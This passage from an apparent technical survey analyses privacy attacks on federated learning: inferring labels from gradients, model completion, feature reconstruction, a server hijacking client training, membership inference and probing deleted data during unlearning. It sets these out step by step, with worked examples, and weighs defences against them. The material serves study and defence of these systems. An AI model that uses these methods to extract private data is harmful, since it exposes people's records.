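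Adding equal noise in every direction is a poor defence when dᴮ has many entries. In a test on images of skin lesions, each person's gradient had 1,600 entries. Li and colleagues added noise with a total variance more than 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient in the batch, and direction scoring still had an AUC above 0.9. The two classes differ mainly along a single line, which receives only 1/1,600 of the noise variance. At a factor of 20, the standard deviation of the noise along that line is √(20/1,600), or about 11%, of the longest gradient's length.

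Their defence, Marvell, puts more of the noise along the line between the average "yes" gradient and the average "no" gradient, and can treat the two classes differently. Within a fixed noise budget, it minimises the difference between the two noisy distributions. If s is that difference, measured by the KL divergence summed in both directions, and s is below 4, then

AUC of any attack ≤ 1/2 + √s/2 − s/8

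For s = 0.04, no attack can exceed an AUC of 0.595. On the skin images, Marvell reduced the AUC of direction scoring to about 0.6. But the limit applies to a single gradient, and B receives a new one each time the same person's record is used again. Li and colleagues leave open whether B could combine these gradients. If the noise is independent each time, averaging would remove some of it.

### Labels from the gradient for a batch

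Encrypting dᴮ doesn't protect the labels if B can still read ∇θᴮ, the gradient of its own parameters. B can read it in the protocol of *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019), where it combines everyone in the batch. The same paper points out how B could undo the combination. In logistic regression, dᴮ is a single number per person, p − y, called the residual. The gradient for each of B's features is the sum of the residuals, each multiplied by that person's value for the feature:

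Σᵢ xᵢⱼ dᵢ = ∇θⱼ

B knows the features and the gradient, so this is a system of linear equations with the residuals as unknowns. Suppose a batch contains two people with features (1, 2) and (3, 1), and B's gradient is (−0.9, 0.2). Then

1·d₁ + 3·d₂ = −0.9

2·d₁ + 1·d₂ = 0.2

The only solution is d₁ = 0.3 and d₂ = −0.4. The first person is a "no" and the second a "yes".

The system has one solution if B has at least as many features as there are people in the batch and no person's features are a linear combination of the others'. If the second person's features had been (2, 4), both equations would have given only the value of d₁ + 2d₂. With a third person in the batch, two features would have given only two equations for three residuals. In either case, B can still look for the residuals that fit best, but some of the labels it infers may be wrong.

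Larger batches don't always protect labels. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (2022) considers the case in which A has labels but no features, so B controls the whole model. It proves that B can determine every label in any batch with probability one. B can calculate each prediction itself, so the only unknowns are the labels, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose B has a single feature, with values of 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1 for three people, and works out from the gradient that the values of the "yes" records add up to 5.4. Only the first and third values give that total, so those two people have "yes" labels. The method can't distinguish between people with identical features, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical as the batch grows.

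Gradient inversion extends the idea to more complicated models and to A's unknown contribution. B searches for the labels ỹ and the outputs ũᴬ of A's bottom model that would have produced the gradient it sees:

minimise over ỹ and ũᴬ:  ‖ ∇θᴮ − ∇θ̃ᴮ(ỹ, ũᴬ) ‖²

*Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) used this approach to recover labels with high accuracy, even though homomorphic encryption protected the messages. It says batch averages are commonly presumed safe.

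Averaging hides some information. Without protection, residual reconstruction leaked 16.0 points on Kang and colleagues' credit data and 26.4 on the vehicle data. Gradient inversion leaked 18.1 and 36.1 points, respectively, while direct label inference leaked 50.0 on both.

### Labels from the trained local model

Training teaches B's bottom model to pick out whatever in B's features helps to predict the labels. Model completion uses this skill after training is over:

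1. B takes part in training as usual and keeps its trained bottom model.
2. It adds a few new layers on top, to replace the top model it can't see.
3. It trains the completed model on a small number of labelled records, together with its many unlabelled ones.
4. It predicts the label of anyone whose features it has, including people who were never in the training data.

In logistic regression, B doesn't need the labelled records because it can apply the function that turns scores into probabilities directly to its own output.

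Fu and colleagues gave B the left half of every CIFAR-10 image. With 40 labelled images, four per class, the attack labelled 80% of the 50,000 training images correctly, compared with 17% when B started from an untrained bottom model. With only ten labelled images, it labelled 66% correctly. On breast tissue images, the attack used 70 labelled examples and reached an F1 score of 0.76 on the training records, while the joint model scored 0.83 on new records. A few dozen labels are not hard to get. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its employees.

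The attack weakens as B holds fewer features. On the advertising data, B could infer hardly any labels with an eighth of the features, but was right more than 65% of the time with over 35% of them. In a federation of ten participants, B's F1 score on the tissue images was 0.64. It rose to 0.76 when B secretly added two features that other participants also held, as a bank and a finance company might both know a customer's income.

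B can also cheat during training to make the joint model depend on it more. In Fu and colleagues' active version, B takes larger training steps as long as successive steps point the same way, and smaller ones when they start to reverse. B's bottom model therefore improves quickly, and A's top model learns to rely on it. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, this raised the attack's accuracy on training records from 72% to 78%. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed, so A would not notice the attack by monitoring accuracy.

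These attacks are hard to stop by altering gradients. Rounding the gradients reduced the active attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25%, but it also reduced the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 60%. Combining noise and compression to get the same attack accuracy reduced the joint model's accuracy to about 40%. One small amount of noise made the attack stronger, perhaps because it made B's model more robust. The underlying problem is that A wants B's model to produce outputs that make the label easy to predict, and B can use the same outputs to predict it.

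### Features from intermediate outputs

The label-holding party can attack in the other direction, because it receives uᴮ, the output of B's bottom model for each person. If A also had B's bottom model, it could search for features that produce the same output. In model inversion, A builds a substitute:

1. A completes training and keeps its own models.
2. It trains a substitute for B's bottom model on some labelled records that have B's kind of features, while holding its own models fixed.
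3. For each person, it searches for the features x that minimise ‖uᴮ − f̃ᴮ(x)‖², where f̃ᴮ is the substitute.

Because A's models stay fixed, the substitute has to produce outputs that A's top model can already interpret, which pushes the substitute towards B's real model.

Kang and colleagues tested the attack on Fashion-MNIST clothing images that they had cut in half between the parties. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical:

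| Condition | Hetero neural network | Split neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, A knows the structure of B's model | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| A uses different convolutional layers | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| A uses fully connected layers instead | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| B trains on blends of two images (MixUp) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| B trains on blends of four images | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B adds a PRECODE module | 0.02 | 0.02 |

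PRECODE passes data through a bottleneck that makes the output partly random. It lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points, while blending four images lowered it by two to three. Kang and colleagues conclude that B can prevent model inversion by keeping its model's structure secret. The table supports this only if A guesses the structure badly. A kept three-quarters of its score with different convolutional layers in the hetero network, and an attacker could also try several structures.

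*UIFV* (2024) describes four versions of a reconstruction attack by A, a label-holding party that follows the protocol. The versions differ in whether A has data similar to B's, the ability to query B's model, both, or only a small number of B's actual training records. Keeping the structure of B's model secret probably helps less against an attacker that can query the model or already has matching pairs of features and outputs.

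### Taking control of the other party's training

A malicious label-holding party doesn't have to guess what B's model has learned, because it sends the gradients that B learns from. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, demonstrated this on split learning, in which a client runs the first layers of a network on its data and a server runs the rest. The server has the same position as A in a split neural network. It needs unlabelled data of the same general kind as the client's, such as other photos of faces, but none of the client's own records. It trains three networks:

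- a pilot network, which turns the server's own images into outputs of the same size as the client's;
- an inverse network, which turns the pilot's outputs back into images;
- a discriminator, which learns to tell the pilot's outputs from the client's.

The server sends the client a gradient that would make the client's outputs harder for the discriminator to tell from the pilot's, instead of the gradient for the agreed task. The client applies it as it would any other. After enough rounds, the client's outputs follow the same pattern as the pilot's, and the server can feed them to the inverse network to recover the client's images.

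Accurately recovering handwritten digits and clothing images took about 1,000 rounds, and recovering photos of celebrities took about 3,000. The server controls how long training lasts, because the client relies on it to report how well the model is doing. Using a different collection of faces as the server's data made almost no difference. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the server's data, the server could still reconstruct that digit, usually only slightly worse than the rest.

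The server can instead infer a chosen trait by replacing the inverse network with a classifier. The classifier identified the gender of the person in a photo with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction. This attack requires examples labelled with the trait.

Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but hardly reduced its final quality. An existing defence adds a penalty to the client's training whenever the client's outputs depend too closely on its inputs. Pasquini and colleagues report that their attack can get around this defence. The server controls the other part of the client's training signal, so it can enlarge its own gradients until they outweigh the penalty.

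Monitoring the gradients works better. *URVFL* (2024) reports that two detectors, SplitGuard and Gradient Scrutinizer, greatly reduce the success of such attacks, since the client can stop training when the gradients look wrong. It also presents an attack on vertical training designed to pass these checks.

### How well the protections worked

Kang and colleagues tested six ways of altering dᴮ against the label attacks. Four add noise: Laplace noise, isotropic Gaussian noise (equal in all directions), Marvell, and max-norm, a simpler method from the same paper as Marvell. The other two are rounding and compression, which keeps only the largest entries. They scored each protection from 0 to 5 on both leakage and lost performance, and its overall score is the lower of the two. A performance loss of up to half a percentage point scores 5, and a loss of more than six points scores 0.

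The table gives one of the best-scoring protections in each of seven tests. Leakage and loss are in percentage points of AUC or accuracy.

| Attack | Joint model and data | Leakage without protection | Protection | Leakage with protection | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label inference | Logistic regression, credit | 50.0 | Isotropic noise | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient inversion | Logistic regression, vehicles | 36.1 | Isotropic noise | 8.3 | 1.0 |
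| Norm scoring | Hetero network, breast tissue | 33.3 | Marvell | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Direction scoring | Hetero network, breast tissue | 50.0 | Marvell | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Model completion | Logistic regression, credit | 21.8 | Isotropic noise | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| Model completion | Hetero network, web photos in 10 classes | 31.3 | Laplace noise | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| Model completion | Split network, CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | None scored above 0 | – | – |

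Noise stopped most of the attacks that use gradients, with little loss of performance. However, on the advertising data with a split network, the noise defense Marvell still leaked 13.3 points to direction scoring and reduced performance by 4.9 points. Compression and rounding were unreliable defenses. In the hetero network for breast tissue, compression reduced the leakage to direction scoring only from 50 points to 47.7.

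Isotropic noise worked much better here than in Li and colleagues' test on skin images. In the logistic regressions, dᴮ has only one number per person, so the noise cannot fall in directions that don't affect the attack. Kang and colleagues also allowed far more noise, with a total variance of up to 625 times the squared length of the longest gradient.

Model completion was much harder to prevent. On CIFAR-10 with a split network, the strongest noise still left 14.3 points of leakage and lowered accuracy by 25.1 points from 65.7%. On the vehicle data, however, isotropic noise cut leakage from 41.7 points to 1.0 and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Scores were also good on breast tissue, but the attack leaked only 5.1 points there without any protection, so those scores are weak evidence that the protections work.

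Every protection was less effective against model completion in split networks than in hetero ones, and Kang and colleagues advise against using split networks in production. In a split network, the model uses only B's features, so its predictions depend more on B's bottom model.

Cryptography can help by hiding B's own bottom model from B. Kang and colleagues list a protocol that protects both the parameters and the messages without losing accuracy. They did not test it, and they warn that such methods can increase computation and communication by orders of magnitude.

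### Whether model completion is still hard to prevent

Researchers still treated model completion as an open problem in 2025. *VMask* (2025) calls the existing defences impractical, partly because A cannot adjust the strength of the protection to the accuracy and computing power it needs. It finds that some layers of B's model contribute more to the attack than others, and masks only selected layers. *LADSG* (2025) aims to stop several of Fu and colleagues' attacks with one defence that disguises the labels and replaces gradients with similar ones.

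Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that model completion is weaker than it looks, because B's model learns mainly to describe its features. The attack then succeeds only when groups in the features happen to match the labels, as the shapes of handwritten digits match their names. They tested this by merging classes, for example into odd and even digits. They did the same for a clustering attack from *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022), which sorts B's outputs into groups and treats each group as a class. On the digits, the reported accuracy of model completion fell from 93.9% to 18.7%, while the joint model's accuracy stayed about the same.

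Most of that fall comes from the way they report accuracy. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they divide the attack's accuracy by the accuracy of guessing on the new task, then multiply by the accuracy of guessing on the original one. For odd and even digits, this means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so even a perfect attack would score 20%. Reversing the conversion turns 18.7% into 93.3%, so B could tell odd digits from even ones almost exactly as well as it could recognise the digits themselves. The clustering attack's accuracy also appears to fall, from 85.5% to 17.0%, but it was 85.0% before the conversion.

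The results on other data are mixed. On the original ten classes of CIFAR-10, model completion was right 30% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When Liu and colleagues merged the classes into five, it was right about 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clustering attack fell to the level of guessing on photos of house numbers, where it had been only 20.5% accurate to begin with. Model completion stayed above the level of guessing in every two-party test.

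They also offer a proof that deeper layers contain more information about the labels. The proof treats the labels as outputs of the model, but real labels exist before training, and a layer can't contain more information about them than the features it was computed from. A deeper layer can still make the labels easier to infer, which is enough to motivate their defence of moving layers from B's bottom model to A's top model. B then keeps only the early layers, from which labels are harder to infer.

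Liu and colleagues tested the defence on the original classes, so the conversion does not affect these figures. B held all the features, and A took over three of B's layers:

| Data | Model completion before | After | Clustering before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.5% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 18.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.8% | 26.5% | 44.3% | 13.8% |
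| House numbers (SVHN) | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 20.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 79.8% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 36.3% |

This defence barely changed the joint model's accuracy. It often works well against clustering. It also weakens model completion, but that attack remains far more accurate than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time on the first four datasets and about 2% on the traffic signs. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that model completion is hard to prevent therefore still holds for defences that leave B's model readable. A also cannot rely on B lacking labelled examples, because *LEA* (2026) presents an attack that works without them.

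Moving layers to A also shifts some of the risk to B. With fewer layers transforming B's features, uᴮ stays closer to the raw data, so A can reconstruct the features more easily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a balance, but they did not measure how much more the features leak. A bank that protects its default records this way might expose more of the invoice agency's data about the same firms.

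## When the attack runs

The phase column in Kang and colleagues' table allows only two values, training and inference. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers more stages, from setting up access to the data, through preparation, training and deployment, to making predictions. Neither scheme includes deletion. A participant may later ask for its data to be removed from the model, which gives an adversary another chance to gain information.

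### Matching records before training

In vertical training, each party already learns which people it shares with the other when they match their records. Yu and colleagues therefore say that membership inference doesn't apply there, but the matching still causes a loss of privacy.

The party with the shorter list usually reveals a larger share of it. Suppose a clinic with 1,000 patients matches records with a bank that has a million customers, including 900 of the patients. The bank learns the names of 90% of the clinic's patients, while the clinic learns the names of 0.09% of the bank's customers. Yu and colleagues describe a matching protocol designed to protect the smaller party. They also warn against matching several lists two at a time, because the first two parties then see their full overlap, including people who aren't on the third party's list.

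*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) proposes aligning the records on the union of the two lists instead of their intersection. Each party creates synthetic records for the people it doesn't have, so neither learns who is on both lists. The smaller the overlap, the smaller the share of rows with real data from both parties. Two lists of 1,000 people each, with 200 in common, have a union of 1,800, and only 11% of those rows contain real data from both. The parties also have to keep membership secret during training, since the label-holding party might be able to tell synthetic records from real ones by the outputs it receives.

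### Why gradient inversion works best early

Du and colleagues trained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and ran gradient inversion in every round. The attack worked only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, an older convolutional network, reconstructions stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15, which is worse than a plain grey image typically scores.

They explain this by how smoothly the gradient changes with the image. Leaving out the weights they give to different layers, their measure is

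smoothness = 1 / average of ‖g(x) − g(x + δ)‖

Here g(x) is the gradient that image x produces, and δ is a small random change to the image. The smoothness is 2 if such changes move the gradient by 0.5 on average, and 0.2 if they move it by 5. Gradient inversion improves its guess in small steps, so it easily gets stuck when each step changes the gradient abruptly. In the experiments, reconstruction worked while smoothness was high and tended to fail after it dropped.

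Guo and colleagues also found that the attack did worse on trained models than on untrained ones, but they explain it differently. As a model learns, the gradients of different records become more alike, so a wrong guess can match the client's gradient almost as well as the right one. Suppose the client's image has the gradient (1.0, 0.2). On an untrained model, a wrong image might have the gradient (0.2, 1.0), which is a cosine distance of 0.62 from the client's. On a trained model, the same wrong image might have the gradient (1.0, 0.3), at a distance of 0.004.

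They support this partly with a plot in which the gradients of different CIFAR-100 images lie closer together for the trained model. The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so comparing two such plots is weak evidence. Their measurements on images with the same label support the general mechanism better. The cosine similarity between one image's gradient and its batch's gradient was about 0 when no other image in the batch shared its label, 0.74 when one other did and 0.95 when all four images had the same label. Reconstruction got worse as more images shared a label.

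The two explanations seem to conflict, because small changes to an image alter its gradient a lot in one, while quite different images produce similar gradients in the other. Both could be true if Du and colleagues' measure mainly reflects changes in the gradient's length, since Guo and colleagues compare directions. In that case, many wrong images would fit nearly as well as the right one, and the search would have no smooth path between them. Neither group tested the two explanations together.

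The point at which inversion stops working also depends on the attack. FedLeak, a stronger search, recovered recognisable images in tests that started from pre-trained weights and included attacks as late as round 10,000. Guo and colleagues list which kinds of attack depend on the model's training:

| Attack | Affected by how well trained the model is? |
|---|---|
| Search for matching images | Yes |
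| Search among the images a fixed generator can produce | No |
| Search that adjusts the generator itself | Yes |
| Separate model trained to turn gradients into images | No |
| Server adds a layer to the model | No |
| Server alters existing parameters | Yes |

The "no" for the fixed generator is less worrying than it looks, because the generator produces only images that resemble the client's in content. An added layer is more serious because it can return exact copies in any round.

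Du and colleagues suggest concentrating defences on the vulnerable part of training. That could work against an honest-but-curious server that relies on a search, as long as clients start protecting their updates in the first round. But a malicious server could send a client untrained parameters late in training, although the client could notice the sudden, large drop in the model's accuracy.

### Why membership inference gains from later rounds

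A membership test that compares losses works better later in training, because the model has had more time to fit individual records. In experiments in *United We Defend*, the average losses of members and non-members moved much further apart after 60 rounds. Protecting only the early rounds would therefore leave clients exposed as this attack becomes stronger.

The sign of membership in an update can weaken as training proceeds, however. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* explains that a record the model has already fitted changes the update very little. In the earlier inner-product example, a record with a squared gradient length of 4 contributed 0.4 to the signal from a client with 10 records. If training shortens that gradient to a tenth of its length, the contribution falls to 0.004. The other records' contributions may shrink too, but noise of a fixed size then hides the signal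 more easily. An attacker who runs the record through the model, by contrast, can treat its short gradient as a sign of membership. Late in training, the model may therefore reveal more about membership than the update does.

Attackers can also combine weak evidence from many rounds. Suppose one round separates members from non-members by half a standard deviation. If false positives and false negatives are equally likely, a test on that round is wrong 40% of the time. With independent evidence from 16 rounds, the separation grows to 2 standard deviations and the error falls to 16%. With 64 rounds, the error falls to about 2%. The improvement is smaller in practice because successive models resemble each other, so the evidence from different rounds isn't independent.

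FedMIA combines rounds in this way and uses every client's updates, not just the target's. The other clients' updates help show what an update looks like without the record. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* describes another attack, in which the adversary first mislabels chosen records and then tracks the model's confidence over time.

Defences that reduce overfitting in the final model don't stop these attacks, because the adversary has already seen the earlier versions. *United We Defend* proposes that a group of clients train on different classes in each round, and on fewer records as training goes on. Each client then uses the same records less often, but the group still covers every class. The clients also add noise that cancels out across the group. The defence substantially weakened seven multi-round attacks on three datasets, with a small loss of accuracy.

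When only some clients defend themselves, their records become easier to tell apart from those of undefended clients, even if the defended records look the same as records from outside the federation. An attacker who already knows that a record is in the federation could use this difference to work out who holds it.

Bai and colleagues contrast attacks during federated training with attacks on centrally trained models, which usually happen only after release. An attack during training gives a defender some chance to detect the adversary while it is running. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes auditing clients within each round for this reason, but its timing check does not detect passive attackers.

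### Using the finished model

Encryption during training can leave an adversary with something to use later. Yu and colleagues distinguish three levels of cryptographic protection in vertical training, and give an attack that can still work at each:

| What the protection hides | What a participant can still read | Attack that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between the parties | The gradients of its own model | Inferring labels by gradient matching |
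| Those messages and gradients | Its own trained model | Model completion |
| All of these, including its own trained model | The joint model's prediction scores | Reconstructing features from the scores |

The last attack assumes that the adversary can request predictions without restriction. A vertical federation can limit requests, because each one needs the other parties' cooperation. The adversary also can't choose the other parties' features, which rules out attacks that need full control of the input. In horizontal training, a client can run any number of tests on its own copy of the model, and nobody else can count them.

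### Deleting a participant's data

Laws that give people a right to be forgotten have led researchers to develop federated unlearning, which removes a record, a class or a whole client's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Bai and colleagues note that people can use membership inference to check whether an operator has really deleted a record. A curious client can run the same test if it kept a copy of the old model, which unlearning doesn't erase. If a person's record has a low loss on the old model but a much higher loss on the new one, the record was probably in the training data and has probably been deleted.

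A deletion can single out one person's data, whereas an ordinary training round mixes data from many participants. In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025), an honest-but-curious server records the model's parameters throughout the process. It estimates the gradient of the deleted data from the difference between the versions, then reconstructs features or labels from that gradient. *DRAUN* (2025) uses the updates that a client sends to remove its data, and the attacker doesn't need to know the client's unlearning algorithm.

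Labels are easier to recover. The attack in *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) succeeded every time a client removed a whole class or all its data, if clients held similar mixtures of data. When a client deleted only 1% of its data, the success rate ranged from 62.3% to 93%.

Quan and Montana (2026), in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning*, show that a malicious client can recover deleted data even when the deletion doesn't visibly change the model. They study a system in which a fixed image model turns each picture into a list of features x, and the clients train only a linear classifier W on top. The server stores two sums over all the records:

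S = Σ x xᵀ  and  G = Σ x yᵀ

W = (S + γI)⁻¹ G

Here y marks the record's class, I is the identity matrix and γ is a fixed constant that stabilises the calculation. To delete a record, the server subtracts its contribution from both sums and sends out the new W.

With one feature and one class, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose S + γ = 20 and G = 10, so W = 0.5. Someone deletes a record with x = 2 and y = 1. This subtracts 4 from S and 2 from G, so W = 8/16, which is still 0.5. A client that only compares the classifiers learns nothing, but a malicious client can probe the server before and after the deletion:

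1. Before the deletion, it adds a record (1, 1) and asks the server to delete (−1, 1), which never existed. S stays the same, G rises by 2 and W becomes 12/20 = 0.6.
2. Since adding 2 to G raised W by 0.1, S + γ must be 2/0.1 = 20, and G was 0.5 × 20 = 10. The client then reverses its change.
3. After the deletion, it repeats the probe. W rises from 0.5 to 10/16 = 0.625, so S + γ is now 2/0.125 = 16 and G is 8.
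4. The differences are 4 and 2. Since y can only be 0 or 1, the deleted record had x = 2 and y = 1.

The client doesn't need to know γ, because it cancels when the client subtracts one result from the other.

Real systems need more probes. With 512 features and 10 classes, each response gives at most 10 independent equations for every row of the unknown matrix, so the client needs at least 52 responses. Quan and Montana's tests with random probes always failed with 51 responses and always succeeded with 52. A first attack takes 109 server responses, including 104 for the probes before and after the deletion.

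In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack recovered the label of every deleted record when the server sent W as 64-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, it was much worse at recovering individual records. The attack also recovers a record's features, although turning those into an image would take a further attack. The client can resubmit whatever it recovers and so undo the deletion.

The attack requires a server that sends out the complete classifier after every change. No other client may change the model during either set of probes, and only one deletion may occur between them. If several changes occur, the attacker learns only their combined effect. Checking that a deleted record existed would stop the fake deletions, but the attacker can also probe by adding its own genuine records, and most of these additions look normal individually. Sending the classifier less often is a stronger defence,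 because at one update a week, collecting 109 responses would take about two years.

### Recording three times instead of one phase

Kang and colleagues' table lists model completion under inference, although the attack relies on a bottom model from training. Restricting access to predictions, as the table might lead a defender to do, wouldn't help, because the feature-holding party runs the attack on its own model and features.

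Sabotage can also span several rounds. In the PGLC attack, malicious clients alter the shared model and then wait for an honest client to train on an image of a chosen class. The attack is correctly classified under "training", but that label doesn't show the delay between the sabotage and the leak, when a defender could still act.

A classification could instead record when the adversary collects information, when it interferes and when it draws its conclusion:

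| Attack | Collects information | Interferes | Draws its conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model completion, passive version | Throughout training | Never | After training, whenever it wants a label |
| PGLC | In each round after the model has been altered | Over several rounds near the end of training | After an honest client trains on an image of the chosen class |
| Quan and Montana's probing | Before and after a deletion | Before and after the deletion | After the second set of probes |

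Each column points to a different defence. Encryption or noise has to be in place when the adversary collects information, while inspection can catch the adversary only when it interferes. The final step usually runs on the adversary's own computer, where nobody else can see or stop it, possibly years later. A server that stored its clients' updates in 2020 could use an attack published in 2025 to reconstruct their data.

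## What the adversary must already know

Besides the update and the model, an attacker may need the number of records, their labels, the client's training settings or data similar to the client's. An impressive reconstruction may depend more on this auxiliary information than on the update.

### What the server can work out for itself

Papers often assume that the adversary knows the batch size, but in many cases the adversary can calculate it from the weight gradient of a fully connected layer. For example, if three rows of that gradient are (4, 6, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (7, 11, 0), the third is 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so only two rows are linearly independent. Every row is a combination of the layer's inputs, which suggests that the batch held two records. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that the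 number of linearly independent rows, called the rank of the matrix, typically equals the batch size if the layer is large enough and nobody has added noise.

If the server is unsure of the batch size, it can overestimate it. In tests, a moderate overestimate generally did no harm and sometimes improved the reconstructions. The scores covered only the best B images, where B is the true batch size, which assumes that an attacker can discard the bad ones. Bad reconstructions are easy to spot in photographs but much harder to spot in rows of a table.

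The server can often work out labels too. Du and colleagues describe attacks that count how many records of each class a batch contains. In most reconstruction experiments, researchers therefore give the attacker the correct labels and measure only how well it recovers the images. But a label, such as a purchase, can also be private, and these experiments don't count its exposure as a loss.

Local training settings are harder to calculate, though a server can try plausible values. Guo and colleagues also tested a server that simulated the client's training with the wrong settings. When the client made two passes in batches of 16, that server scored 13.7 decibels, compared with 11.6 for a server that ignored local training and 15.2 for one that knew the settings. When the client made one pass in batches of 8, it scored 11.8, barely better than the 11.5 for the server that ignored local training.

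### Six levels of assumptions

Du and colleagues rank what gradient inversion attacks assume by how easily a server could get it in practice:

| Level | Assumption | Their reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The gradient, the model, the data's dimensions and the number of records | The server has these anyway |
| 1 | General regularities, such as the smoothness of photographs | Anyone can know them |
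| 2 | The distribution of the client's data | Clients needn't disclose it, but public data may be close |
| 3 | Local learning rate, batch size, number of passes and optimiser | The server typically doesn't have them |
| 4 | Batch normalisation statistics | Clients needn't send them, and other layers can do the same job |
| 5 | Malicious behaviour | Clients can easily detect it |

They regard levels 0 and 1 as realistic, levels 2 to 4 as strong assumptions and level 5 as excessive. Of the 38 attacks they list, 14 need only level 0 or 1.

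Level 5 doesn't belong on this scale, because it describes what the adversary does, while the other levels describe what it knows. Diana and colleagues' server alters the model but knows only the range of each feature. The server in the trap weights attack also alters the model, but needs similar data to tune its changes. Du and colleagues mention that data when they describe trap weights, yet their list assigns the attack only levels 0 and 5. SEER trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. Du and colleagues class its server as malicious, but assign the attack levels 0 and 2 and omit level 5.

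Some attacks would be hard to classify even with a separate column for conduct. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna et al., 2026) describes an attack on clients that fine-tune a vision transformer with LoRA. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses positional embeddings, lists of numbers that mark where each patch belongs. If training leaves those numbers fixed, the update contains little information about position, and the attack tends to return the patches in the wrong order. The server therefore prescribes a model with trainable positional embeddings in its layers, whose gradients supply the missing information. On CIFAR-10, this improved an existing attack by 10.1 decibels.

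Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it chooses the architecture before training, as servers normally do, and then follows the protocol. They add that the extra embeddings make the model more accurate, so clients would have a reason to accept them. The label is defensible, but a server that made the same change halfway through training would be malicious, and clients would lose just as much privacy.

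The order of levels 2 to 4 depends on the protocol. In many systems the server sets the learning rate and the number of local passes, which makes level 3 easier to reach than level 2. The server reaches level 4 without effort if clients send their normalisation statistics with every update. Those statistics are then a privacy vulnerability by Kang and colleagues' definition, rather than auxiliary information, because they depend on private data and the server can see them. A defender can remove this vulnerability by keeping the statistics on the client.

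### Normalisation statistics

A batch normalisation layer calculates a mean and a variance for each channel, meaning the outputs of one filter for the whole batch. A server that knows the mean μₗ and variance σₗ² of the channels in each layer l can add a penalty to its search:

Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ‖ + ‖σₗ²(x) − σₗ²‖ )

Here μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the values that the guessed images x produce. If a channel had only two outputs, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, they would have to be 2 and 4, and the server would be unsure only of their order. Real channels have far more outputs, so the mean and variance constrain them much less. But a standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 channels, which gives the server 9,600 extra numbers to match. By comparison, one CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and a batch of 16 has 49,152.

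Clients normally send only running averages of these statistics. Under the usual default, each training step updates an average like this:

new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × batch

Earlier attacks used the new average as if it described the client's batch, although nine-tenths of it is the value that the server itself had sent out. Valadi and colleagues solve for the part they want:

batch = 10 × new − 9 × old

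If the server sent 0.50 and received 0.53, the batch's mean was 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.80. An attack that used 0.53 as its target would optimise the images towards the wrong mean. The variance needs the same calculation, plus a small correction because the running average stores a slightly larger estimate than the one the layer uses.

Valadi and colleagues tested this on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution. Structural similarity rose from 0.030 with the running averages to 0.054 with the exact statistics. It was 0.040 when the server received no statistics and estimated them from other images, but the researchers chose those images by how well the reconstruction turned out, which a real attacker couldn't check.

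All three scores are very low, and they poorly reflect what a person would see in the images. Reconstructions made with the exact statistics scored 0.041 on the version of the model that normalises after each convolution, and they showed nothing meaningful. Those made with the estimated statistics scored 0.040 on the first version and kept recognisable structure.

The recovery is exact only for a single local step. After two steps, the client returns

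new = 0.81 × old + 0.09 × batch 1 + 0.10 × batch 2

and the server can find the weighted sum of the two batches' means but not either one. It also has to know the averaging rule. Any noise in the returned average grows tenfold in the calculation, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1.

### Similar data and image generators

A server with data like the client's can train a generator G, a model that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. It then searches for z instead of searching for the pixels:

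minimise over z:  D( ∇ℓ(wₜ; G(z), y), gₖ ) + λ R(z)

This search is much smaller, because z may have only a hundred or so numbers. Every guess also looks like a real picture rather than coloured noise. However, the server can find only images that the generator can produce, and the client's photograph is probably not one of them.

Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the client's gradient with random noise and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. As long as the attack had the correct label, it still produced convincing images of the right class. Those images can't have come from the client's data, because the label was the only information about that data the attack received. With a generator trained on ImageNet, attacks on CIFAR-100 images didn't even produce images of the right class.

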